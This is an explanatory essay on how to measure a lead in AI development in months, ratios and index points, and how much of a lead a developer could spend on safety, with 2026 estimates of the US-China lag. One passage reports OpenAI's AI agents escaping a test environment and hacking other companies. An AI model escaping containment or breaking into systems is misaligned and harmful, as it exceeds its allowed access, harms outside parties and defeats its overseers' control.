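# How to measure a lead in AI development, and how much of it can be spent on safety

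## What is a lead, and why might it buy safety?

In AI development, a lead is the distance between whoever has the most capable AI, the leader, and whoever comes next, the follower. Both can be companies or both can be countries, and the size of the lead can depend on which are being compared. If two American companies are nearly tied but both are well ahead of anyone in China, the United States has a long lead while its best company has almost none.

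People usually want a lead in AI because it can bring customers, military strength, or a say in how the technology develops. Since at least 2014, people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have seen another use for one. A developer that is far enough ahead could slow down or pause, and use the time to make its systems safer before anyone overtakes it. How much time it has depends on the size of the lead, which depends on how the lead is measured.

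### Six months, threefold, seven points

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical AI developers. Alder's best system can finish programming jobs that take a skilled person twelve hours. Birch's best system can finish four-hour jobs, a level Alder reached six months ago. On a capability index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score, Alder has 157 points and Birch has 150. Alder could truthfully describe its lead as a threefold difference in job length, as six months, or as seven points.

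The calendar lead is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, which here is six months. This is the most intuitive figure, but it measures only how long Alder took to get from four hours to twelve. Birch might cover the same ground in three months, with Alder's example to copy, or in a year, if it has fewer chips. The catch-up time, which is how long Birch would need to draw level if Alder stopped today, is a separate quantity and harder to find out.

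The third measure is the capability ratio, which is the leader's level divided by the follower's. A ratio is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, such as hours of work or amount of computing power. The index has no true zero, so its makers could add a thousand to every score without changing any fact about the systems, but Alder's lead over Birch would shrink from 4.7% to 0.6%.

The capability gap is the leader's level minus the follower's, which here is seven points on the index. Subtraction is valid on the index, but the gap has to be reported with its scale, because Alder's gap is also eight hours when measured in task length. Someone who hears only "seven points" cannot know whether that is a lot.

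Alder presumably wants to stay ahead by some amount, whether to keep its customers or to keep a hostile government from getting there first. That amount is its required margin. The rest of its lead is its safety slack, which is the time, computing power or capability that it can give up for safety. If Alder has to keep two of its six months, its slack is four months. If it has to stay 1.5 times ahead in task length, it can let its advantage halve. If it has to keep five of its seven points, its slack is two points. These margins are not equivalent, so a company that adopted all three would run out of slack on one before the others.

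### The argument for spending it

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed front-runners' leads and worried about a race between projects. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, explained in *Superintelligence 28* that when several projects are close to the goal and the first to reach it will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety to improve their chances of winning. Bostrom treated a team's performance as depending on its capability and on how much its safety precautions hold it back. A team far enough ahead can take precautions and still be in front. Grace added that precautions must also benefit the team that takes them, since otherwise nobody would take any, and that the winner has to live in the world its system produces.

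In the book, Bostrom also suggested that brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains, might lengthen the front-runner's lead. As Grace put it in *Superintelligence 27*, that group could then perhaps develop AI with little disturbance from others.

Bostrom (2017) gave the fullest early statement of this idea in an article on how openly AI developers should share their work. He considers a case where designing, building and testing a way to control an AI takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is fully functional. In a tight race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful developer. In a looser race, the front-runner may have enough "slack" to do it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity, calls using a lead this way "burning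 a lead". He distinguishes it from dropping out of the race, where a developer stops even though it will fall behind.

The argument runs in four steps, each with a premise that could be false.

1. The leader slows down or stops, and for some time nobody overtakes it. This assumes that the follower is as far behind as the leader thinks, and does not close in much faster than expected.
2. The leader uses the time for safety work. This assumes that time was what the work lacked, and that the leader really does spend it that way.
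3. The leader resumes while it is still in front. This assumes that enough of the lead remains to protect whatever made being first worthwhile.
4. The safer system arrives first, and the world is better off for it. This assumes that the leader is the more careful of the two, and that its head start helps against the less careful system coming up behind.

Whether the follower narrows the gap depends heavily on computing power, which comes from the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI. The same chips can be used to train stronger models, run safety experiments or serve customers, so slowing down largely means moving them away from training. One proposal in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would have American companies devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making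 models more capable. A follower not bound by such a rule could still use as many of its chips as it likes to catch up.

The follower also gains from diffusion, the progress it gets from the leader's own work through publications, hiring, theft or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Diffusion makes following easier than leading. Bostrom considered the extreme case, in which everybody has the same algorithms and developers differ mainly in computing power and data. But diffusion also makes the follower's pace depend on the leader's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. A leader may therefore have more time than it fears if its rival relies mostly on copying rather than on its own research.

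Most of the safety work is alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. Whether more time helps alignment depends a good deal on when that time comes. Bostrom's six months matter because, in his example, some necessary part of the control mechanism can only be invented or installed once the rest of the AI is highly developed. If researchers could do that work years earlier, on weaker systems, they would not need a lead at the end. Carlsmith puts a lot of weight on AI systems doing alignment research, but he says it still matters how much time those systems have, even if they work very quickly.

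It is harder for a leader to pause and resume in front during a takeoff, when AI speeds up AI research and capability grows faster and faster. Developers already use AI to write much of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a further step, systems "capable of fully building their own successors". In an illustrative example, the AI Futures Project puts a year and a half between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI progresses far more in a month of that stretch than in a month before it. A leader that pauses during this period has much more capable systems to help with its safety work, but its lead also shrinks much faster if the follower has entered its own takeoff.

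A lead delays the follower's AI but does not by itself prevent it. Bostrom suggested that the front-runner might use the time to achieve enough global coordination to stop anyone from launching more efficient but less desirable AI. That is a lot to achieve in the time available, and it seems to require a leader with great power over everyone else. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give one project such power, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. So the premise that a head start is decisive is strongest in a fast takeoff, which is also when the leader gives up the most by pausing.

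Carlsmith adds that even if every premise holds, a leader that uses its lead for safety work has only as much time as the lead provides. That may not be much if everyone is racing, including those who race to gain a lead they can use for safety.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

For a decade this was mostly an argument among researchers, but in July 2026 it became an industry matter. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. OpenAI was at or near the front, and it had paused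 unilaterally, at least for a while.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In this debate, pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without necessarily stopping it. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text, with 1,224 signatures at that point, and collects reactions. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately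 pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they wanted only the possibility of a pause. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. By one count on the day of publication, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously absent.

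Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger is extreme, accused the letter's signatories of understating it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divided the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that the option to pace is a good response. It found empirical support for the first, though with much uncertainty, and mainly qualitative arguments for the other two. It also called "pacing" a vague term. But IFP itself recommended a group of measures to extend the American lead, such as tighter controls on chips and better protection against distillation and theft, with the stated purpose of gaining time to manage the risks.

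The letter is partly an argument against relying on one company to burn its lead, since the signatories complain that nobody dares to slow down alone. Nolan reports that outside experts also think a company that did so would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, doesn't expect people to be willing to burn a whole lead very often. Leads still matter when companies coordinate. If all the American companies slow down together, none of them loses its place to another, and the lead that matters is then the one between the United States and China.

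This became explicit on September 12, 2026, when the heads of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei came first, writing in an essay that the American lead over authoritarian governments limits how far democracies can slow down, followed by Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who argued that day that a slowdown just lets adversaries catch up, and he publicly dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Both Amodei's limit and this objection depend on the size of the American lead, but the two sides disagree about whether it is large enough to allow a slowdown.

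A limit of this kind needs a unit, and the literature has never settled on one. Bostrom's examples of what a developer might give up for safety use several. Six months of extra work is a delay, which can be compared with a lead in calendar time. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, the loss is a ratio. If some of an AI's capabilities are curtailed, the loss is part of a gap. Alder, with its six months and its factor of three, could stay ahead after a five-month delay if Birch merely kept to Alder's old pace, but not with anything close to a hundredfold handicap.

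The measures can also diverge without anyone noticing. Suppose Alder and Birch both double their pace on the index and stay seven points apart. Alder's lead is still seven points, but at the new speed that is three months instead of six. If Alder now stops all other work for the six-month safety programme it planned when its lead was six months, Birch will finish the period seven points ahead. A leader therefore has to decide which measure to use when working out how much of its lead it can spend.

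## How do months, ratios and differences convert into one another?

Converting a lead from one measure into another requires knowing or assuming how the leader's capability has grown. Let C(t) be the leader's level at time t. If the calendar lead is L months, the follower is now at the level the leader had reached L months ago, which is C(t − L). The capability ratio is C(t) ÷ C(t − L), and the capability gap is C(t) − C(t − L). Neither formula includes the follower's own speed, which determines the catch-up time.

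### Three growth laws

Under linear growth, the leader gains the same amount, b, every month, so a lead of L months is always a gap of b × L. Suppose Alder adds 10,000 chips a month and Birch is six months behind on the same path, so the gap is always 60,000 chips. When Alder has 120,000 chips, it has twice as many as Birch. By the time Alder has 600,000, Birch has 540,000 and the ratio has fallen to 1.11.

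Under exponential growth, the level doubles over a fixed period, the doubling time d. A leader that is L months ahead has doubled its level L/d times since it was where the follower is now, so the ratio between them is 2^(L/d). This ratio doesn't depend on the date, so a lead that stays constant in months also stays constant as a ratio. The difference between their levels keeps growing, because it is a fixed share of a rising level. A ratio r converts back to a lead of d × log₂ r months, where log₂ r is the number of doublings in r. Alder's threefold lead in task length is about 1.58 doublings, which took it six months, so its doubling time has been about 3.8 months. Halving a ratio always shortens the lead by one doubling time, whether the ratio falls from eight to four or from two to one.

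Growth can also be faster than exponential, as people expect in a takeoff. In a simple version, the monthly gain is proportional to the square of the level C, because a better system gives researchers more to build on and also does more of the building. The solution is C = 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. No real system would reach infinity, so T is only a reference point for how far the acceleration has gone. A follower L months behind is at 1/(T − t + L), so the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's is 1 + L/(T − t). This ratio rises as t approaches T, even if the lag stays at L months.

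| Growth law | Leader's level, C | Ratio for a lead of L | Gap for a lead of L | Lead in months for a ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | C/(C − bL) | bL | C(1 − 1/r)/b |
| Exponential | C₀ × 2^(t/d) | 2^(L/d) | C × (1 − 2^(−L/d)) | d × log₂ r |
| Faster than exponential | 1/(T − t) | 1 + L/(T − t) | L/[(T − t)(T − t + L)] | (r − 1)(T − t) |

Here is a numerical example of the third law, which is the least familiar. The leader's level one year before T is defined as 1, and the follower is always six months behind.

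| Months before T | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap | Calendar lead if the ratio were 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 6 months |
| 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 2.67 | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 12 | 1.71 | 7 | 10.29 | 0.5 months |

The last column shows a different follower, which always has two-thirds of the leader's capability. Its distance in time shrinks from six months to about two weeks. Both kinds of follower are plausible. A company that does all its own research and merely started later would stay a fixed time behind. One that relies on diffusion might instead stay at a fixed fraction of the leader's level, if what it can copy improves along with the leader. These two cases diverge quickly during a takeoff, and "the lead is unchanged" could mean that either the time gap or the ratio has stayed the same.

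### Six months, in hours of work

The best-known capability measure with a true zero is task length. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on mostly software tasks, then had AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In early 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour and was doubling about every seven months.

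By November 2026, both the time horizon and its doubling time had changed substantially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A hypothetical follower six months behind that frontier would be 1.67 doublings behind, so the ratio between their horizons would be 2^1.67, or about 3.2. The follower could do tasks of about 8.5 hours, a difference of 18.5 hours.

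If the frontier is one hour and doubles every seven months, the same six-month lead is 0.86 of a doubling, so the ratio is 1.8, the follower is at 33 minutes and the gap is 27 minutes. The previous example has the same calendar lead, but its ratio is three-quarters higher and its gap is about 41 times as large. Accurate figures could therefore support either the claim that the leader was pulling away or the claim that nothing had happened.

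Converting ratios and differences back into months is just as unstable. A ratio of 3.2 meant a lead of nearly twelve months at the older pace and means six months now. A gap of 27 minutes used to be a lead of half a year, but at a 27-hour frontier it is less than three days. An 18.5-hour gap could not have existed in early 2025, because no system could do a task even a tenth that long.

The ratio and the lead in months are also more reliable than the gap in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the task times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error affected leader and follower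 alike, the 18.5-hour gap could be as small as 8 hours or as large as 42, while the ratio would still be 3.2 and the lead six months. For a six-month lead, changing the doubling time by 10% moves the ratio only to about 2.9 or 3.6.

That reassurance doesn't hold when the error affects only one system. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, which at 3.6 months per doubling is about 13 months of progress, more than twice the lead in the example. Cotra attributed the uncertainty to a test set that had few very long tasks, and the best models could already complete nearly all of it. METR has since added harder tasks, but the problem still matters for measuring leads, because the leading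 system is always the one closest to completing every task.

### Zeros, steps and logarithms

Hours of work allow all this arithmetic because zero hours means no work. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, records only order, so one can make any change that keeps the order. An interval scale, such as temperature in centigrade or Fahrenheit, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so one can multiply all its values by one constant and add another. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, so one can change only the unit.

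In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) call a numerical claim meaningful only if it stays true, or stays false, under every permitted change of scale. Suppose yesterday's high was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110. The ratio is 1.10. In centigrade the same highs are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. "Today was 10% hotter" is therefore true in Fahrenheit but not in centigrade, so it isn't meaningful in this sense. A ratio of two temperature changes is meaningful, because subtracting one reading from another removes the arbitrary zero, and dividing one difference by another removes the unit.

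In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson criticised the use of Stevens's types as a guide for designing statistical software. Their criticism is a fair warning against treating the types as a list of forbidden operations. Suppes and Zinnes would partly agree, because on their account one must judge the whole claim, not just the operation in it. For example, dividing one difference by another is valid on an interval scale.

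Taking logarithms turns a ratio into a difference, so log(27 ÷ 8.5) equals log 27 minus log 8.5. On a chart whose vertical axis shows the logarithm of task length, a threefold lead is the same vertical distance everywhere, and exponential growth is a straight line. The same lead can therefore be described as a ratio or, after taking logarithms, as a gap. This requires a scale with a true zero, so it works for hours but not for temperatures in centigrade.

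Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests, has been rising linearly, while METR's task lengths have risen exponentially over much the same period. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same trend with the vertical axis transformed, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

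Lewis gives an example of the problem with using hours to measure capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If each extra minute represented the same gain in capability, that single update would be a bigger advance than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in horizons comes from people as much as from AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. On that view, a threefold lead in task length is a real threefold difference in hours, but it doesn't mean three times the capability.

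### Turning index points into months

Epoch's index is the obvious source for measuring a capability gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind it. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on a test is an S-shaped function of α × (C − D), so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The predictions stay the same if one adds the same number to every capability and difficulty, or multiplies them all by a constant and divides the slopes by it. Someone therefore has to choose the scale's zero and unit, because the test results don't determine them.

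Percentage leads on these capability scales are meaningless because they depend on where zero is set. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of a test called WinoGrande. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, a lead of 46%. For its public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, which reduces the lead to 15%.

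Comparisons between differences changed much less. On the earlier scale, the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was 1.25 times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In the data Epoch used in September 2026, it was 1.19 times. The ratio changed because Epoch had added tests and models and revised its statistical method, and the new zero did not affect it.

Dividing a gap in points by the pace of progress converts it into months. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. The pace for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. Alder's seven points are therefore worth six months at the recent pace and fourteen at the non-reasoning pace. Ho and colleagues made the same kind of conversion in 2025, when the ten best models were within about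 0.2 units of one another on the study's original scale. The frontier was gaining 0.55 units a year, so the spread was a little over four months. Their 95% range for the pace, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, gives a spread of about three and a half months to a little over five.

Dividing the gap by the pace cancels the index's arbitrary unit, because both are measured in points. If the index is stretched at some levels, that will largely cancel too, as long as the pace comes from the same part of the scale as the gap. The index may well be stretched in this way. Epoch AI intends ten points to be equally impressive anywhere on the index, but Lewis objects that the equal steps come from the assumed S-shaped curve, and that other curves fit the data about as well. He also suspects that part of the 2024 acceleration reflects a wave of new tests that suited reasoning models. These objections are a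 bigger problem for comparing a seven-point gap today with one in 2023 than for converting either gap into months.

Measurement error does not cancel out. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the top model in its September analysis, was 6.4 points wide, or about five and a half months of progress at the current pace. An index lead of a month or two is much smaller than the width of that interval.

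Points also convert into ratios of task length. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation

task length = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

to the models that had both measurements, and it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. Because C sits in the exponent, adding a fixed amount to it multiplies the task length by a fixed factor. When the index launched, Epoch AI put one doubling at roughly five points. At 14 points a year and 3.6 months per doubling, it would now be closer to four. This exchange rate is an observed regularity between two sets of tests and could drift further, so it is safer to convert each measure into months separately and see whether they agree.

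### Which claims survive a change of scale

We need only an ordinal scale to say that Alder is ahead, or even that it is six months ahead. The calendar lead is the time since Alder passed Birch's present level. Squaring every score, taking logarithms or adding a thousand points would not change the date when that happened, because none of these changes the order of the scores. Stevens noted that calendar dates have an arbitrary zero but periods of time do not. A six-month lead is therefore twice as long as a three-month one, even where nobody can say what "twice as capable" would mean.

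A ratio stays the same when the unit changes, so a threefold lead in task length is threefold in hours or in minutes. It changes if the zero point moves or if the values are converted to logarithms. A difference needs a stated unit, and it can be compared with differences at other levels only if the steps on the scale are equal. If Lewis is right about the index, a lead in months is the only one of the three measures that doesn't require a defense of the scale.

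A lead in months can change when capability is measured with a different test, even though rescaling one test's scores leaves it unchanged. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a software test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. Google's models showed the reverse. Two such companies could each be months ahead of the other, one in code and one in vision, so anyone reporting a lead in months still has to name what was measured.

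The frontier also moves in jumps, which complicates the conversion. In Epoch's data, the best score rose from 158.6 to 161.7 on April 23, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The frontier passed both 159 and 161 points that day, so a follower at 159 and one at 161 have the same calendar lag. On Epoch's trend line, the two scores are about seven weeks apart, which is a large share of a lead of a few months.

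A lead of a given number of months also represents more progress when the pace is faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, add that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR was significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. If the central estimate is right, a six-month lead at the new pace represents as much progress as a one-year lead did at the old one. If AI causes most of the speed-up, growth may also be moving towards the third law, where each month brings more progress than the one before. Later months may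 then be worth more for safety work too, depending on how the leader uses them.

Alder can use these conversions to work out how long it could stop under each of its three possible margins. Suppose that once it stops, Birch repeats Alder's last six months of progress at the pace Alder went. Alder could then stop for four months and keep a two-month lead. To stay 1.5 times ahead in task length, it could stop for one doubling, or 3.8 months. To keep five of its seven index points, it could stop for seven weeks, the time Birch needs to gain two points at 14 points a year. The first two margins allow nearly the same time even though they sound quite different, and the third allows less than half as much even though it sounds no stricter.

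## How far ahead is the leader in late 2026?

American companies still have the most capable models, and most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind them. A few put the lag at weeks, and by one measure the performance gap was only about 3% in the autumn. No single company has a lead of this size, because the two leading American developers are roughly level.

### Months between the United States and China

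The lead used to be longer. Some experts put it at three years or more in late 2022, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). In 2025 the security company Recorded Future estimated the lead at three to six months, and the AI Futures Project used the same range in a scenario that ran through 2028. Epoch AI compared the best US and Chinese models on its capability index and found that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

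Several groups measured the lead again in 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) covered only the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to put the general lag of open-weight models behind proprietary ones at four to eight months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's task lengths, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) analysed Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released on July 16.

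| Who measured | What they compared | Scale | Date (2026) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | Epoch's index | January to May | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | Nine tests in five areas | April | 8 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models | Hacking tests | July | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the US frontier | Epoch's index | July | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
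| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the US frontier | Artificial Analysis index | July | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models | METR's task lengths | September | 4.4 months |

Three of these rows compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than China with the United States. The two comparisons mostly coincide because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the first would miss a strong closed Chinese model. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

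Even for a single model, the lag depends on which older model it is matched with. Digital Today explains that CAISI got eight months because DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, UK AISI placed the same model between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* got five months by matching DeepSeek V4 Pro with models from November 2025, and eight or nine by matching it with earlier ones. Estimates for one model can therefore range from five to nine months, even before accounting for errors in the scores.

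The jumps in the frontier also make lags harder to measure. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average four months and eight index points behind. At the usual 14 points a year, eight points would be about seven months. The jumps may explain part of the difference, since followers several points apart can have the same lag in months. The lag tends to be short when counted from the first American model that was at least as good as the follower, and long when counted from the last one that was worse. scaling01 therefore reports a range for Kimi K3, as well as a lag of 6.1 months between the two countries' fitted trend lines.

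### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

Kimi K3 prompted talk of a lead measured in weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, where people judge the web pages that models build. Chow, of the *South China Morning Post*, wrote that the American lead had "seemingly" shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, had just released a competing model.

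Kimi K3's lag is quite different on the two indexes in the table. On the one from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, it was about six weeks behind. More than half of that index's weight is on agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 does best. On Epoch's index, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, level with American models from February and March 2026, which puts Kimi K3 about five months behind. The score's 90% interval is 153.9 to 158.2, so at 14 points a year, the lag could be anywhere from three to seven months.

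Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The agencies also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of 41 flaws, and the best American models achieved it on an average of 20. A developer that worries mainly about cyberattacks would therefore estimate a much larger American lead than one that sells website-building tools.

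A calendar lead also leaves out how much the leader has improved since it passed the follower's level. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April, was well above Kimi K3, but it didn't lengthen Kimi K3's lag, because the lag is measured from the American models that Kimi K3 had matched. To allow for this, scaling01 projected when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview. The central estimates ran from late December 2026 to early March 2027, eight and a half to eleven months after Mythos Preview's release.

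The lag is shortest on the day the follower releases a model, and it grows by a day every day until the next release. The American models that match Kimi K3 on Epoch's index were nine or ten months old by early December. Chinese companies have since released newer models, including GLM-5.3 from Z.ai in August and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September, so the current lag is probably shorter. But American companies have also been releasing models, and ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. The summer releases seem to have shortened the lag for a while without ending it,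 and four to nine months is a reasonable range for the end of the year.

### Gaps in per cent

Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models were 6% behind in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3% after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Anyone who reads these percentages as shares of a lead would conclude that most of the American lead disappeared within months.

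But most test scores can't go above 100%, so the gap in percentage points shrinks as both sides approach that limit. Suppose Alder's model passes six tasks for each one it fails, this ratio triples every six months, and Birch is always exactly six months behind.

| | Alder's score | Birch's score | Birch's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85.7% | 66.7% | 22% |
| After six months | 94.7% | 85.7% | 9.5% |
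| After a year | 98.2% | 94.7% | 3.5% |

The shortfall shrinks from 22% to 3.5% in a year, although Birch hasn't gained any time on Alder. At the end of the year, Birch's model still fails almost three times as often as Alder's. UK AISI and CAISI avoid this problem by using a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. On that scale, Birch would be about 190 points behind on all three dates.

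Leading models now score at or near the maximum on several hard tests. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. Z.ai later reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, against 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model of the same name scored 100% on ExploitBench and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best American score on ExploitBench can't rise any further, so any rise in the best Chinese score will narrow the gap, however fast American models improve at hacking.

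The ceiling doesn't explain everything. When scaling01 converted scores on the Artificial Analysis index to a scale without one, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai were still improving faster than their American rivals. Following may be easier than leading, and distillation may have helped. Developers can also train for the abilities that well-known tests measure. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it published results on 35 tests, and the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35 tests, 24 were about images or agent tasks, and none covered hacking, biology or very long documents. On FrontierMath, which wasn't included, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

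Percentages from different sources also disagree. China Daily cites Stanford University's AI Index, which had the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence's figures from around that time were several times larger. A percentage lead depends on where the scale's zero is set, so Stanford's figures can't be converted into Bloomberg's, and neither can be converted into months. The fall from 15% to 3% is decent evidence that Chinese models are now good at what those tests cover, but it is little help in estimating how long an American pause could last.

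### Internal and public models

Outsiders can usually date a model only from its release, which may come months after training ends. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, Anthropic finished training the first Mythos model in January 2026, began using it internally in February and released a preview in April, after a delay over cybersecurity concerns. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, and gave a figure of 83.8% for Mythos 5. Z.ai had caught up with Mythos on that test about four months after the preview's release but seven months after training ended, though it was still well behind on ExploitBench.

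Chinese companies also take time to release their models, so only the difference between their delay and American companies' delay distorts the lag. Adding three months to every estimate would therefore be wrong. Noahpinion thinks Z.ai probably had far fewer safety concerns to hold it up, and scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add another month to the lead.

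The American government can widen that difference. *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners* reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-5.6 from the public for a time at the government's request. If a rule like this delays American releases by two months but not Chinese ones, the public lead shrinks by two months, even if no Chinese model has improved.

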